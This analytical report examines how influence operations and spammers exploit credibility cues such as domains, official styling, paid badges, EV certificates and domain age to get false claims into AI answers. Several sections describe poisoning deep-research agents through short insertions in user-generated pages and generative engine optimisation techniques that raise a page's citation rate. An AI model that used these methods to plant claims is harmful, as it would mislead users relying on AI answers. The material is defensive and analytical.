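RRN was still online in March 2026, at rrn.com.tr. DomainTools found that the operation had registered its domains in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024, and inferred from their repetitive names that a script generated them. That is plausible, but one person could easily type 48 names by hand. The data contain no later burst, so the report is better evidence that the central site survived than that the operation still copies newspapers on its original scale.

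### Spam on other people's addresses

An adversary who cannot register a .gov or .edu address may be able to hack an existing site and put a page there. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* for the European Commission, estimated that about 25% of the phishing domains they examined from 2021 belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked. Hacked sites made up 42% of the abused domains under the country suffixes of EU members. Under newer suffixes, attackers more often registered their own domains.

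404 Media's *Why Was Nvidia Hosting Blogs About 'Brazilian Facesitting Fart Games'?* describes a spam operation that published pages on neglected parts of large organisations' websites. It had placed more than 62,000 AI-generated articles on what seemed to be a disused events site of the chip company Nvidia. It also had pages on sites belonging to Stanford University and the broadcaster NPR, and on the US government's vaccines.gov. The articles answered popular searches, such as those for local restaurants and salons, and sent visitors on to a marketing site. Nvidia's pages went offline within two hours of a reporter's enquiry, which suggests that nobody at the company had been monitoring them.

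At least one of the inventions appeared in an AI answer. Google's AI Overview described Thumpers, a nonexistent cat café in Portland, as "a popular destination for cat lovers". The search results included a dead link on the University of California, Riverside website, and 404 Media concluded that Google's system had ingested the page before it disappeared. The answer also mixed in details of a real café in Buffalo and falsely said it would reopen on 1 June 2025. This is a single trivial case, and the query named the invented café, so no legitimate page competed with the spam. A page about an invented clinic or benefits office would fill a data void in the same way.

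Posting on a reputable site that accepts public contributions is easier still. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied AI agents that run many searches and then write a report with citations. The agents kept returning to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit. The researchers simulated adding as few as 13 words to one such page by altering what the agent received from the search engine, without posting anything. The altered text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. When it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned what the text promoted, in one example a nonexistent restaurant in Austin. Multiplying the two ranges gives roughly 22–39% of all runs.

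The simulation leaves out moderators, who might delete such a comment before any agent read it. But after the research first got publicity, several online communities reported real attempts to influence AI answers, and a forum on medical supplements changed its moderation. When Zhang and colleagues excluded pages written by the public, the attack stopped working but the agents' reports got worse.

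In all these cases the address is genuine, and the mistake is treating it as the author's name, as in Donath's example of whoi.edu.

### What an address can tell a model

An exact match with a known address is strong evidence of who runs a site. Software that compares a site's whole registered name and suffix with washingtonpost.com will reject a perfect copy at washingtonpost.pm, along with any replacement the forger registers. Unlike a blocklist, a list of genuine addresses doesn't have to grow each time the forger moves. To pass the check, an adversary would have to take over the newspaper's site or its account with the registrar. The main limit is that a small honest newspaper may not be on anyone's list.

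A plausible domain name that matches nothing on the list is almost no evidence of credibility, because anyone can register one for a few dollars. A famous name with an unfamiliar suffix is suspicious but not proof of forgery. The Baltic news site Delfi publishes at delfi.ee, delfi.lv and delfi.lt, while delfi.top belonged to Doppelgänger.

AI has made a plausible newspaper name even less informative about whether a source is credible. Copying a newspaper's page was already easy in 2022, but filling an invented newspaper with articles still took writers. According to the affidavit, Doppelgänger used OpenAI accounts to write and edit material for RRN and its other brands. In the DomainTools podcast, researchers describe invented small-town American newspapers with copied or AI-written stories, and estimate that one person can now do what once took a team. AI writing tools do not give anyone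 control of a real newspaper's domain, such as washingtonpost.com. AI that helped people break into websites would make taking control easier, but the adversary would still have to succeed against that particular site.

A restricted suffix such as .gov is good evidence that an eligible body holds the domain, but weaker evidence that it wrote a given page. Spam can even outnumber the genuine pages on a neglected subdomain. A model can identify some of this spam by checking whether a page's subject suits the site. The spam on vaccines.gov included an article about the planes in *Top Gun*, which a health agency has no reason to publish. This check would not catch a false article about vaccines.

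## The Foundation to Battle Injustice and official styling

Whereas Doppelgänger borrowed the names of real newspapers, another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, is an invented institution that looks like a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group until his death in 2023, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, published by the British think tank Demos in July 2026, Carl Miller, Hannah Perry and Flynn Devine tested how five language models handled the Foundation's stories. About one in six answers served the operation's aims.

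### Three websites and 437 links

The Foundation, also known as r-FBI, claims to expose discrimination and investigate persecution. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that Miller called the stories Demos chose "lurid". One alleged that Ukraine turns dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. Another blamed the country's power shortages on President Zelensky's cryptocurrency mining.

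Glavcom's *Чат-боти почали поширювати російські фейки про Зеленського*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting in *The Times*, describes three websites that support these stories. The first poses as an authoritative NGO. The second looks like a news service and publishes many short articles, which multiply online mentions of r-FBI. The third imitates a Western foreign policy journal, and its articles seem to be written more for software than for people.

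Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models cited the operation's material through 437 different links, and calls the technique "synthetic laundering" because it makes one source look like many. The number of links is a poor measure of support for the claims, since they all lead back to one operation, like the Pravda network's copies of a single Telegram post.

r-FBI is part of a larger Russian operation known as Storm-1516, which has produced more than 190 false stories since 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*. A typical story starts with a fake witness, often in an AI-generated video. Minor blogs and Telegram channels spread it until a careless Western outlet repeats it without mentioning where it came from. Chatbots have also mistaken Storm-1516's invented local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post",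 for real ones, as Lawfare reports.

The Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelgänger, has similar plans. Leaked documents describe its "Project 2026", a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence what search engines and AI systems treat as reliable.

### 600 questions to five models

The Demos researchers turned 50 claims from ten r-FBI articles into 600 questions in English, French and German, phrased as ordinary users might ask them. Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت* gives the fullest account of this design. Five models produced 3,000 answers, so each model apparently answered each question once.

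| Result | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Served the operation's aims | 16.6% | 498 |
| Discussed the claim without revealing the source's status | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim to some degree | 52% | 1,560 |

The first group includes answers that confirmed the false stories and answers that presented r-FBI's version as a legitimate side of a debate, though Glavcom describes the whole group as confirming the stories. Answers in the second group are those that lack a warning about the source, which is a less serious fault than endorsing the claim.

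The models differed considerably.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Fully debunked the claim in more than half of its answers; best at tying claims to the operation |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Debunked many claims, but often without mentioning the Russian operation |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Similar to Gemini |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | Rarely revealed that the material was misleading |
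| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | Most likely to endorse r-FBI or treat it as credible, in 12% of answers |

The 12% is the highest rate for any single model, yet it is below the 16.6% average for all five, so it must cover a narrower set of answers. Open endorsement was therefore less common than the 16.6% implies, but some endorsements were blatant. When asked about processed human meat in Ukrainian warehouses and shops, GPT-4.1 mini cited an r-FBI article as evidence. Mistral's model supported the cryptocurrency story by citing what it called a months-long r-FBI investigation.

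OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4.1 mini, which had been available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product, Vibe Work, which adds reasoning and context checks. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Observer*, adds that OpenAI said ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources and cites them openly. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company has a team working against foreign influence operations and Claude is designed to present a wide range of perspectives. Google and xAI had not replied to Euronews by the time it published its article.

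OpenAI and Mistral have a point. GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 were small, cheap models from 2025, and Grok 4.20, a newer one, did best. The 16.6% is therefore a poor estimate for the leading chatbots of late 2026. But newer models also repeat false claims. In GDI's test of data voids, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated most of the claims, though Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of those answers and Mistral in only 20%. In the autumn of 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked video about a Texas Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

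The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* makes the more basic objection that Demos never checked whether the models had found the claims on the web or remembered them from training. The links show that the models retrieved the operation's pages at least some of the time, but a model can also recall a claim and then find a page to cite for it. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help separate the two. Counting links can also miss some influence, since GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing sources.

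The questions were also leading, according to the post. Every question concerned a story r-FBI had published, so the results apply to people who ask about those stories, perhaps after seeing them on social media. The results don't measure how many people ask about them.

### The price of looking official

Demos found that the operation's pages were dense with statistics, hedged very little and contained invented chains of attribution, in which a claim is based on a report that is itself based on another supposed source. Of the pages Demos audited, 98% let AI crawlers collect unlimited text.

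Each of these features costs an honest publisher at least as much as it costs a forger, and usually far more.

| Feature | What an honest publisher needs | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Precise statistics | Data that someone has collected | A number |
| Few hedges | Evidence strong enough to justify confidence | Nothing |
| A chain of attribution | Witnesses, documents or earlier reports that exist | Invented names, or a second website |
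| Pages open to crawlers | A setting, and perhaps lost income from the text | The same setting |

These features therefore fail Spence's condition for an informative signal. A model that gives more weight to confident prose even puts careful authors at a disadvantage, because they write "may" when the evidence is thin.

Before generative AI, an operation needed a person who wrote good English and knew how a human rights report or a policy journal normally reads to produce this kind of styling. A language model can now do both. The Pravda network's original articles cost an estimated 2 cents each, and at that rate a thousand articles in the style of a policy journal would cost about $20. Images are also easy to make now. OpenAI found that one person in a Russian operation had used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. An operator also made a profile picture for "American Observer",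 a channel posing as an American outlet. The channel's short description still contained several signs of non-native English, which ChatGPT could have corrected in seconds.

The crawler setting is the weakest of Demos's indicators. The code "max-snippet:-1" lets search engines show a preview of any length. A standard plugin for the website software WordPress adds it automatically, according to flyingpenguin. The same code appears on reputable institutions' pages, including those for Brookings' *Geopolitics*, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, and Demos's own job advertisement, *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*. It is therefore poor evidence that r-FBI was deliberately targeting AI systems.

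The setting is equally useless as a sign of reliability. If 98% of hostile pages have it, its likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.98, or about 1.02, even if every reliable page has it.

Whether a site allows crawlers still affects what models can read. Many major news sites block AI crawlers because they object to unpaid use of their articles, according to *Out of Cite* by Screaming Frog, a company that sells search marketing tools. A newspaper that sells its articles loses money when an AI system gives them away, whereas propagandists want their text copied as widely as possible. When newspapers block crawlers, propaganda faces less competition, and questions that their reporters have covered can become data voids for a model.

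### Tests of generative engine optimisation

Demos found these features on pages that models cited, but it did not test whether the models would have cited plainer versions of the same pages. The evidence on that comes from experiments with generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. They built a simple answer engine in which GPT-3.5 wrote a response from the top five Google results. Then they rewrote one of the five pages and ran the engine again. They measured the page's visibility by the share of the answer that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the beginning. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised visibility by up to about 40%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old trick for search engines, had little or no effect.

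GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the distinction between visibility and belief still matters. Wan and colleagues found that references did little to change which side models took. The two results are compatible if styling mainly helps a page get into an answer and has less effect on which side the model takes when sources disagree. In a data void, no other sources contradict the page, so getting into the answer is enough.

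The five pages also compete for a fixed total of visibility, so they cannot all gain by adding statistics. An honest page that leaves statistics out may lose its place, so honest publishers have to adopt the style to keep up, as the freelancers did with tailored letters.

In a June 2026 test, researchers at Lasso Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, promoted a false medical claim by applying ordinary GEO techniques to a normal-looking website, without hidden code or hidden instructions to the model. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that in some cases the claim reached AI answers 98% of the time. That figure is the best result from a company with an interest in alarming findings, and an average across many claims would be more informative. Still, the test shows that an adversary can sometimes get a false claim into AI answers without breaking into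 any system.

Chinese state television reported a commercial version of this tactic. Investigators used a tool called Liqing to fill the web with fake reviews and rankings of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours, and some still did so a day after the broadcast exposed the fraud. The Cipher Brief reports that subscriptions to such tools cost about $520 to $4,765 for three months, or roughly $2,100 to $19,000 a year. The test combined repetition with styling, so it does not separate their effects.

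Demos counted more than 50 companies that sell GEO services, 15 of them in Britain. It quotes a forecast that the industry will grow from $1.48 billion in 2026 to $17.02 billion in 2034. Most of this work promotes ordinary brands, and Miller does not accuse the companies of waging information warfare. He sees no problem with rewriting a website so that machines can understand it, but objects to secretly manipulating Wikipedia or Reddit on anyone's behalf. However, according to Glavcom's summary, at least two states have already hired public relations firms to use GEO on people in other countries, though Demos did not name them.

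### Bixonimania

The look of scholarship is as easy to imitate as the look of an NGO. In 2026 *Nature* reported on bixonimania, an invented disease that appeared in scholarly-looking preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review). Chatbots then described the disease as real.

A medical paper has a recognisable form, with an abstract, a methods section, numbered references and a table of patients. Readers trust the form because it normally accompanies a study that took months and a review by other specialists. Preprint servers skip the review so that researchers can share results quickly, and posting is usually free. A language model can produce the form in minutes, so the study is the only part that still takes much time or money, and a forger doesn't do it.

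Like the fictitious Danish pilot, an invented disease creates a data void, because doctors do not write articles explaining that bixonimania does not exist.

The case is good evidence that scholarly styling can get an invented disease into chatbots' answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of the styling from the effect of the data void. A useful comparison would put one invented disease in a preprint and another, equally obscure, in a plain blog post.

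### A record that the source cannot erase

r-FBI can change anything on its own websites, but it cannot remove itself from the EU's or the US's list of sanctioned organisations. The listing is a negative record, an entry kept by somebody else that counts against a source. An adversary has no reason to forge one for itself, so the usual worry about credibility cues does not arise. What matters is how much it costs to escape the record.

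Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have sanctioned 5% of hostile sources and one reliable source in 10,000. The likelihood ratio for a listed source is 0.0001/0.05, or 0.002, so a reader who started at even odds would be about 99.8% sure that the source is unreliable. The ratio for an unlisted source is 0.9999/0.95, or 1.05, which raises the chance that it is reliable only from 50% to 51%. A reader can therefore use a sanctions list to reject a few sources with great confidence, but has to judge nearly all the others by different means.

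The list is also only as reliable as the government that compiles it. Governments sanction organisations for their actions and allegiances, which are related to accuracy but not the same. Some ban honest critics, as Russia did when it outlawed the independent news site Meduza as an "undesirable" organisation. Whoever builds a model has to decide which governments' lists to use, and that choice is partly political.

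A sanctioned source can evade its record by changing its name. Setting up a new address and rewording the old articles would take little effort. The bigger drawback is losing everything attached to the old name, including the mentions on other sites that r-FBI's companion sites worked to create. The companion sites already evade the record in part, because a model that looks up the name of the foreign policy journal may find nothing against it.

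r-FBI has kept its name, and the models' behaviour suggests why it could afford to. If no system checks the list, the chance of detection is close to zero and the listing does nothing to deter the source from posing as a human rights group.

### Why the models missed the listing

Miller argues that AI companies should have caught r-FBI long ago because it is openly sanctioned and hardly covert. AI companies have missed other sources too. According to Firstpost, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested four chatbots in 2025, they cited RT, Sputnik, EADaily and the Strategic Culture Foundation, all Russian sources that the EU had banned or sanctioned.

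The simplest explanation is that the article's page does not mention the sanctions listing. A model that retrieves an r-FBI article receives the organisation's name, its self-description and the text of the story. Unless the model retains information about the sanctions from training, or searches for information about the publisher as well as the claim, it can judge the publisher only by its styling. Models also tend to give weight to institutional labels, even invented ones.

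Grok often connected the claims with the operation, which suggests that the information was available. Smaller models probably contain less information about obscure organisations and may be less likely to investigate a source without being told to. Demos attributes the differences between the models to how they retrieve, rank and assess sources, but it compared finished systems, so it could not show which of these mattered.

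A habit of presenting several perspectives may have made matters worse. This makes sense for questions that informed people dispute, but it treats the invented story about dead soldiers as one side of a debate, which was Miller's main complaint about the answers.

Software could check the publisher against sanctions lists before the model reads the page. These lists mainly name people and organisations, while search results give web addresses, so someone has to work out which addresses belong to r-FBI and keep the record up to date. The software also has to distinguish pages that r-FBI publishes from pages that mention it, or it would flag articles that expose the operation.

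The system could then block the page or label it. In GDI's test, blocking made no clear difference to Claude's agreement with the claims. A label would keep the page in view and show the model that the publisher is under sanctions. That would directly address the 30.9% of answers whose fault was that they included nothing about the source, though it would not help with copies on sites that nobody has linked to the operation.

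## Paid badges, website certificates and company registration

A publisher can write its own description, as the Foundation to Battle Injustice did when it posed as a charity, but it has to get a badge, certificate or company number from someone else. How much a reader can learn from one of these depends on what the issuer checks before granting it and what the holder can lose afterwards. Twitter, now called X, gave an unusually clear example in November 2022, when it kept a badge but removed the check behind it.

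### The blue tick at $8 a month

Twitter introduced the blue tick in 2009 to mark the accounts of well-known people and organisations whose identity it had confirmed. The tick was free but not available on demand, so criminals who wanted one generally had to steal an account that had one. In July 2020 hackers tricked Twitter employees into giving them access to the company's internal tools, then advertised a bitcoin scam from the ticked accounts of Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

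On 9 November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the blue tick to subscribers for $7.99 a month without checking who they were. Within two days, people had bought ticks for accounts that posed as companies, politicians and athletes. The best known used the name and logo of the drug company Eli Lilly to announce that insulin was now free. Lilly's share price fell by about 4% the next day, though it is unclear how much the hoax contributed. Twitter stopped the sales on 11 November and resumed them in December with some review of accounts. In April 2023 it began removing the tick from earlier holders who did not pay.

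The fake Lilly account was almost certain to be caught, because the real company would notice it within hours, so *p* in the forging condition was close to 1. But the impersonator risked only $8 and a new account, so *L* was close to zero and the prospect of being caught did not deter them.

The sale also reduced the share of reliable accounts with a tick, because several news organisations, including the *New York Times*, refused to pay. The share of hostile accounts with a tick rose, and both changes lower the likelihood ratio.

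### The European Commission's fine

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X's paid tick accounted for €45 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for keeping poor records of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. The Act does not require platforms to verify anybody, as Poland's telecoms regulator, UKE, points out in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). X was fined over the tick because it sold a "verified" mark that did not confirm who held the account.

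X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accusing the Commission of misreading the law (Newsmax, *Musk's X Challenges EU Fine in First DSA Court Appeal*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press, 2026).

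X changed the tick's name from "Verified" to "Premium". News reports disagree about whether the Commission has approved this. Telecinco's *Bruselas da por buenos los cambios de Musk en la marca azul* (2026) says it accepted X's changes to the tick in July. ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta las medidas correctivas propuestas por X tras imponerle una multa* (2026) says X offered no new remedy for the tick, and a Commission spokesman only noted the new name. ABC Color's version is more likely to be correct, because the measures Telecinco lists concern only advertisements and access to data.

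"Premium" accurately describes a mark that shows payment. But the symbol looks the same as before, and many web pages written before 2022 describe it as proof of identity. A language model trained on those pages may still treat it as proof of identity unless it considers when an account displayed the tick.

### A second Stripe, Inc

Web browsers once had an equivalent of the blue tick. They displayed a company's legal name, and often its country, beside the web address if the site had an extended validation (EV) certificate. A website certificate is a file that lets a browser set up a secure connection and confirm that it has reached the address it asked for. An applicant for an ordinary certificate only has to prove control of the address. For an EV certificate, the issuing company, called a certificate authority, also checks which legal entity is behind the site. EV certificates cost more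 and usually take days or weeks to obtain.

Stripe is a large payments company incorporated in Delaware. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it from the authority Comodo CA. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll's account, in which he paid $100 to set up the company and $77 for the certificate, and spent less than an hour of his time. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after the company was incorporated.

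Apple's Safari browser made the result more dangerous because it hid an EV site's address and showed only the company's name. An attacker therefore did not need a convincing address, as Carroll argued in a passage quoted by Willison in *Extended Validation is Broken*. Carroll spent $177, about 23 times what Doppelgänger paid for vip-news.org, but in Safari that would have made a site at any address look like Stripe's.

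The certificate was accurate, since Carroll's company really was called Stripe, Inc. American companies register with individual states, so a name taken in Delaware may be free in Kentucky. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports that another researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company named "Identity Verified". It also points out that the rules for EV certificates never required the holder to be honest or safe to deal with.

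Comodo CA had no policy for such a case. An employee revoked Carroll's certificate in the spring of 2018, at least four months after it was issued. Comodo CA (2018) then called the revocation an error, because Carroll had not tried to deceive anyone with the certificate, and offered him a new one. In April, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that another authority had issued a certificate to the Kentucky company, and was told that it fully complied with the rules.

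Comodo CA said it would train its staff to treat harmful use of a shared name as grounds for revocation. Revocation punishes a fraud only after someone reports it, and a criminal would have lost at most the $177 spent on the company and certificate.

### What Chrome users did without the company name

An EV certificate could protect people from a copied website only if they noticed when the company name was missing. Thompson and colleagues at Google tested this on Chrome users in January 2019. They hid the company name from a random 1% of users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of Chrome installations.

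| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Form submissions per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Suggested credit card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Site-information panel opened per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. People opened the panel by clicking the company name or the padlock, so showing the name made the target larger and may have led to more accidental clicks. Hiding the name barely changed how often people used the functions inside the panel.

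The experiment imitated an attack in which a fake site differs from the real one only in its certificate. But the sites were genuine, and most visitors probably knew them already and had no reason to look for a company name. Someone who had noticed an odd address might have looked for the company name, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not cover this case.

They also tested Carroll's attack in a survey of 1,242 people in the US and Britain. Each person saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC, in some cases with a Mexican, Russian or Brazilian country code after the company's name. The wrong country code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group remarked on it. In a separate survey, 1,180 people saw a Google login page at an address that ended in tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85%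 said it was Google.

Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar the next year. Google's team explained on the website of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that the name did not protect people as intended, took up space and could be actively confusing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also moved the name because researchers had shown that two companies could hold certificates in the same name, and nobody had fixed the problem in the 18 months since (Hofmann, 2019, *Intent to Ship*).

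Certificate sellers objected. In Sectigo's *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast from the former Comodo CA, the hosts cited university research finding that sites with EV certificates were much less likely to engage in phishing or spread malware. Sectigo profits from EV certificates, but its point is compatible with Google's results, because a cue can separate good sites from bad ones even if visitors ignore it.

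That separation might not last if people or models began to rely on the cue. Few criminals had an EV certificate because they had little reason to buy something their victims did not look at. If a search engine or a language model gave EV sites extra weight, an adversary who expected to gain more than $177 from that weight would have a reason to buy a certificate. A likelihood ratio measured while nobody acts on a cue is therefore a poor forecast of the cue's value after people or models start to act on it.

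### The signature and the vetting

A certificate authority investigates the applicant, then signs the certificate with a secret key. Any browser can then check mathematically that this authority issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. Carroll obtained a genuine signature from Comodo CA by giving it true information about a misleadingly named company.

The signature therefore proves who vouched for the site, but how much to trust them depends on how carefully they vet applicants. Stronger cryptography would not have stopped Carroll, who would have spent less if the vetting had been looser. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, but said these were not an immediate threat to the public.

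Software can use an EV certificate better than people did. The certificate contains the company's registration number and place of incorporation as well as its name. A program that compared these details with the payment company's Delaware registration would have rejected the Kentucky certificate, just as exact matching rejects washingtonpost.pm.

### What a company register records

The details on an EV certificate come largely from a company register. An entry shows that someone filed the required form, usually with a name, an address and a list of directors, and paid a fee. It does not show that the company employs anyone or that its publications are accurate. Registering a charity usually involves more questions, because applicants have to show that its purposes are charitable, but the register's staff do not check the charity's reports for accuracy either.

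The directors' names may also be invented or stolen, because until recently people could set up British companies without proving who they were. Companies House (2025), the UK's registrar, made identity checks compulsory from 18 November 2025 for new directors and for people with significant control over a company. Existing directors had to pass the check when their company filed its next annual statement, during a 12-month transition period.

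The Companies House identity check is free and usually takes minutes. People can use a passport or driving licence, or answer security questions, and then receive a personal code to use for every company they run. The code lets Companies House link several companies to one person, which helps it find criminal networks and people a court has banned from acting as directors. Anyone who does not comply risks a fine or prosecution.

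This check comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than the $8 tick did. An honest director spends a few minutes on it, but a dishonest one must give up anonymity, obtain someone else's documents or persuade another person to serve as director. In the forging condition, the check raises the chance of detection and gives the adversary something to lose. It also burdens some honest publishers, such as an exiled journalist who fears reprisals and may have better reasons than a fraudster to keep their name off a public register.

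More than 1.5 million people had verified their identities by the day the rule took effect, after a voluntary phase that began in April 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much fraud the check prevented, since people who volunteer early are unlikely to be using stolen identities. A better measure would be the share of new companies found to have false directors before and after the change.

Some easier routes remained open when the rule began. Companies House postponed the requirement for limited partnerships and for companies that act as directors of other companies. It also allows authorised agents, such as accountants, to verify their clients, so a careless or corrupt agent can weaken the check. Agents can lose their authorisation, according to *Companies House identity verification*, a guide from the accountants' association ACCA. In October 2025, before the checks became compulsory,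 Companies House published its first list of agents it had suspended or that had given up the role. An adversary can also incorporate in a country with looser checks, and few readers would treat a foreign company number differently.

### Ten cents for a verified account

On social media, a "verified" account is often one whose user has only confirmed a phone number by typing in a code the platform sent by text message. The check is meant to show that a person is behind the account, but companies with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to anyone who wants to open fake accounts.

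*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these codes for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Its creators identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. Software collects prices and the number of codes in stock from a few of these ten. The index averages the prices, giving more weight to sellers and countries with more stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. The table gives averages for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

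| Country, across all platforms | Price per code | Platform, across all countries | Price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

A verification code in Japan costs nearly 50 times as much as one in Britain. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. A country can make fake accounts more expensive on every platform by checking who buys a telephone number. This protection is limited because an adversary can register an account in a country where codes are cheap and use it to address people in one where they are expensive.

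This works less well on WhatsApp and Telegram, which can show other users the account's telephone number and so its country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a code rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram, where the country of registration is harder to see. They infer that influence operations were buying local accounts. A state could easily afford the increase, since 15% of the average WhatsApp price is about 15 cents.

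Prices also depend on quality. Sellers can get virtual numbers cheaply in bulk, but platforms have learned to recognise and block many of them, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. When the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. If both charged 10 cents per code, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first seller and 11 cents from the second. The listed price therefore understates the cost of forgery when a platform detects many of the fakes.

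Registering a thousand accounts on X would cost about $100 at the average price, but buying each one an $8 blue tick would add $8,000 a month. Musk defended the paid tick as a way to make bots expensive. That argument is sound for cheap bots, but it doesn't apply to someone who needs only one convincing account for an afternoon, as the Eli Lilly impersonator did.

### Looking up the entry

The credibility of a registration depends on the check behind it and the accountability it creates. Passing the identity check at Companies House exposes a real person to prosecution, while someone who buys a tick on X risks little more than losing the fee. Neither shows that the holder knows anything about the subject, which is a matter for expert accreditation.

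A model that reads only the words "verified" or "registered company" on a page has no information about the check or the penalty. Looking up the company's number is better, but it confirms only that the company exists. Anyone can copy a genuine number, so the software also has to link the company to the website, for example through an EV certificate or a web address that the company has given to the registrar.

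Once the software has made that connection, it can pass on details from the entry, such as the company's age and whether its directors have proved their identities. A model could then distinguish a publisher whose named directors have filed accounts for ten years from one incorporated last week for $100, even though both are registered companies.

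## The resale of Cambridge Analytica's domain and the worth of domain age

An adversary that wants a web domain with an old registration date can buy one. In September 2025 someone reportedly paid about $30,500 at auction for cambridgeanalytica.org. The domain had belonged to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that closed in 2018 after journalists revealed that it had taken the Facebook data of tens of millions of people without their consent. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, found that the new owner had renamed the site CA Privacy Watch and was using AI to fill it with articles on data, privacy and pop psychology. The articles contained extensive plagiarism, and at least one of the named writers did not exist.

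*Esquire* and *Ars Technica* reportedly cited the site. CyberInsider's *Brave CEO denies user tracking allegations* mistook the new site for the old firm. It described an article accusing the web browser Brave of profiling its users as "a report by Cambridge Analytica", and quoted a denial from Brave's chief executive. One reader made the same mistake, objecting in the comments to printing anything from Cambridge Analytica after its political interference.

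The site kept publishing after Harrison Dupré's article appeared on 30 July 2026. RSS Parrot's *CA Privacy Watch*, an automated feed that relays the site's posts, lists a new article dated 5 August.

### Three ages for one address

Someone had revived the domain before the 2025 buyer did. Tactical Tech's *Investigating compromised websites* (2024) reports that the organisation's staff found the site back online in the summer of 2023. Somebody had restored many of the consultancy's old pages and added Japanese advertisements, and the Twitter icon led to a shop that apparently sold Viagra.

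The registry listed the domain as created on 21 June 2020, although the Internet Archive held copies of the site from 2014. Cambridge Analytica had let its registration lapse, and somebody else registered the name through DropCatch, a service that specialises in lapsed domains.

If the registry deletes a lapsed domain before the next person registers it, the domain gets a new creation date and its registered age starts over. A domain that changes hands before deletion usually keeps its old date, according to the network security company Infoblox. Some auctions take place before deletion and others after it, so Cambridge Analytica's domain had at least three possible ages when Harrison Dupré wrote about it.

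| Starting point | Date | Age on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First copies in the Internet Archive | 2014 | About 12 years |
| Creation date in the registry | June 2020 | 6 years |
| Reported sale to the new owner | September 2025 | 10 months |

The six-year figure assumes that the registration did not lapse again before the 2025 sale. Only the ten months apply to the current publisher, and the creation date does not show them.

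### Why age seemed informative

Most abusive sites don't last long. Once security companies put them on blocklists, they bring in little money and their owners stop paying for them. A site that has survived for years is therefore less likely to be abusive.

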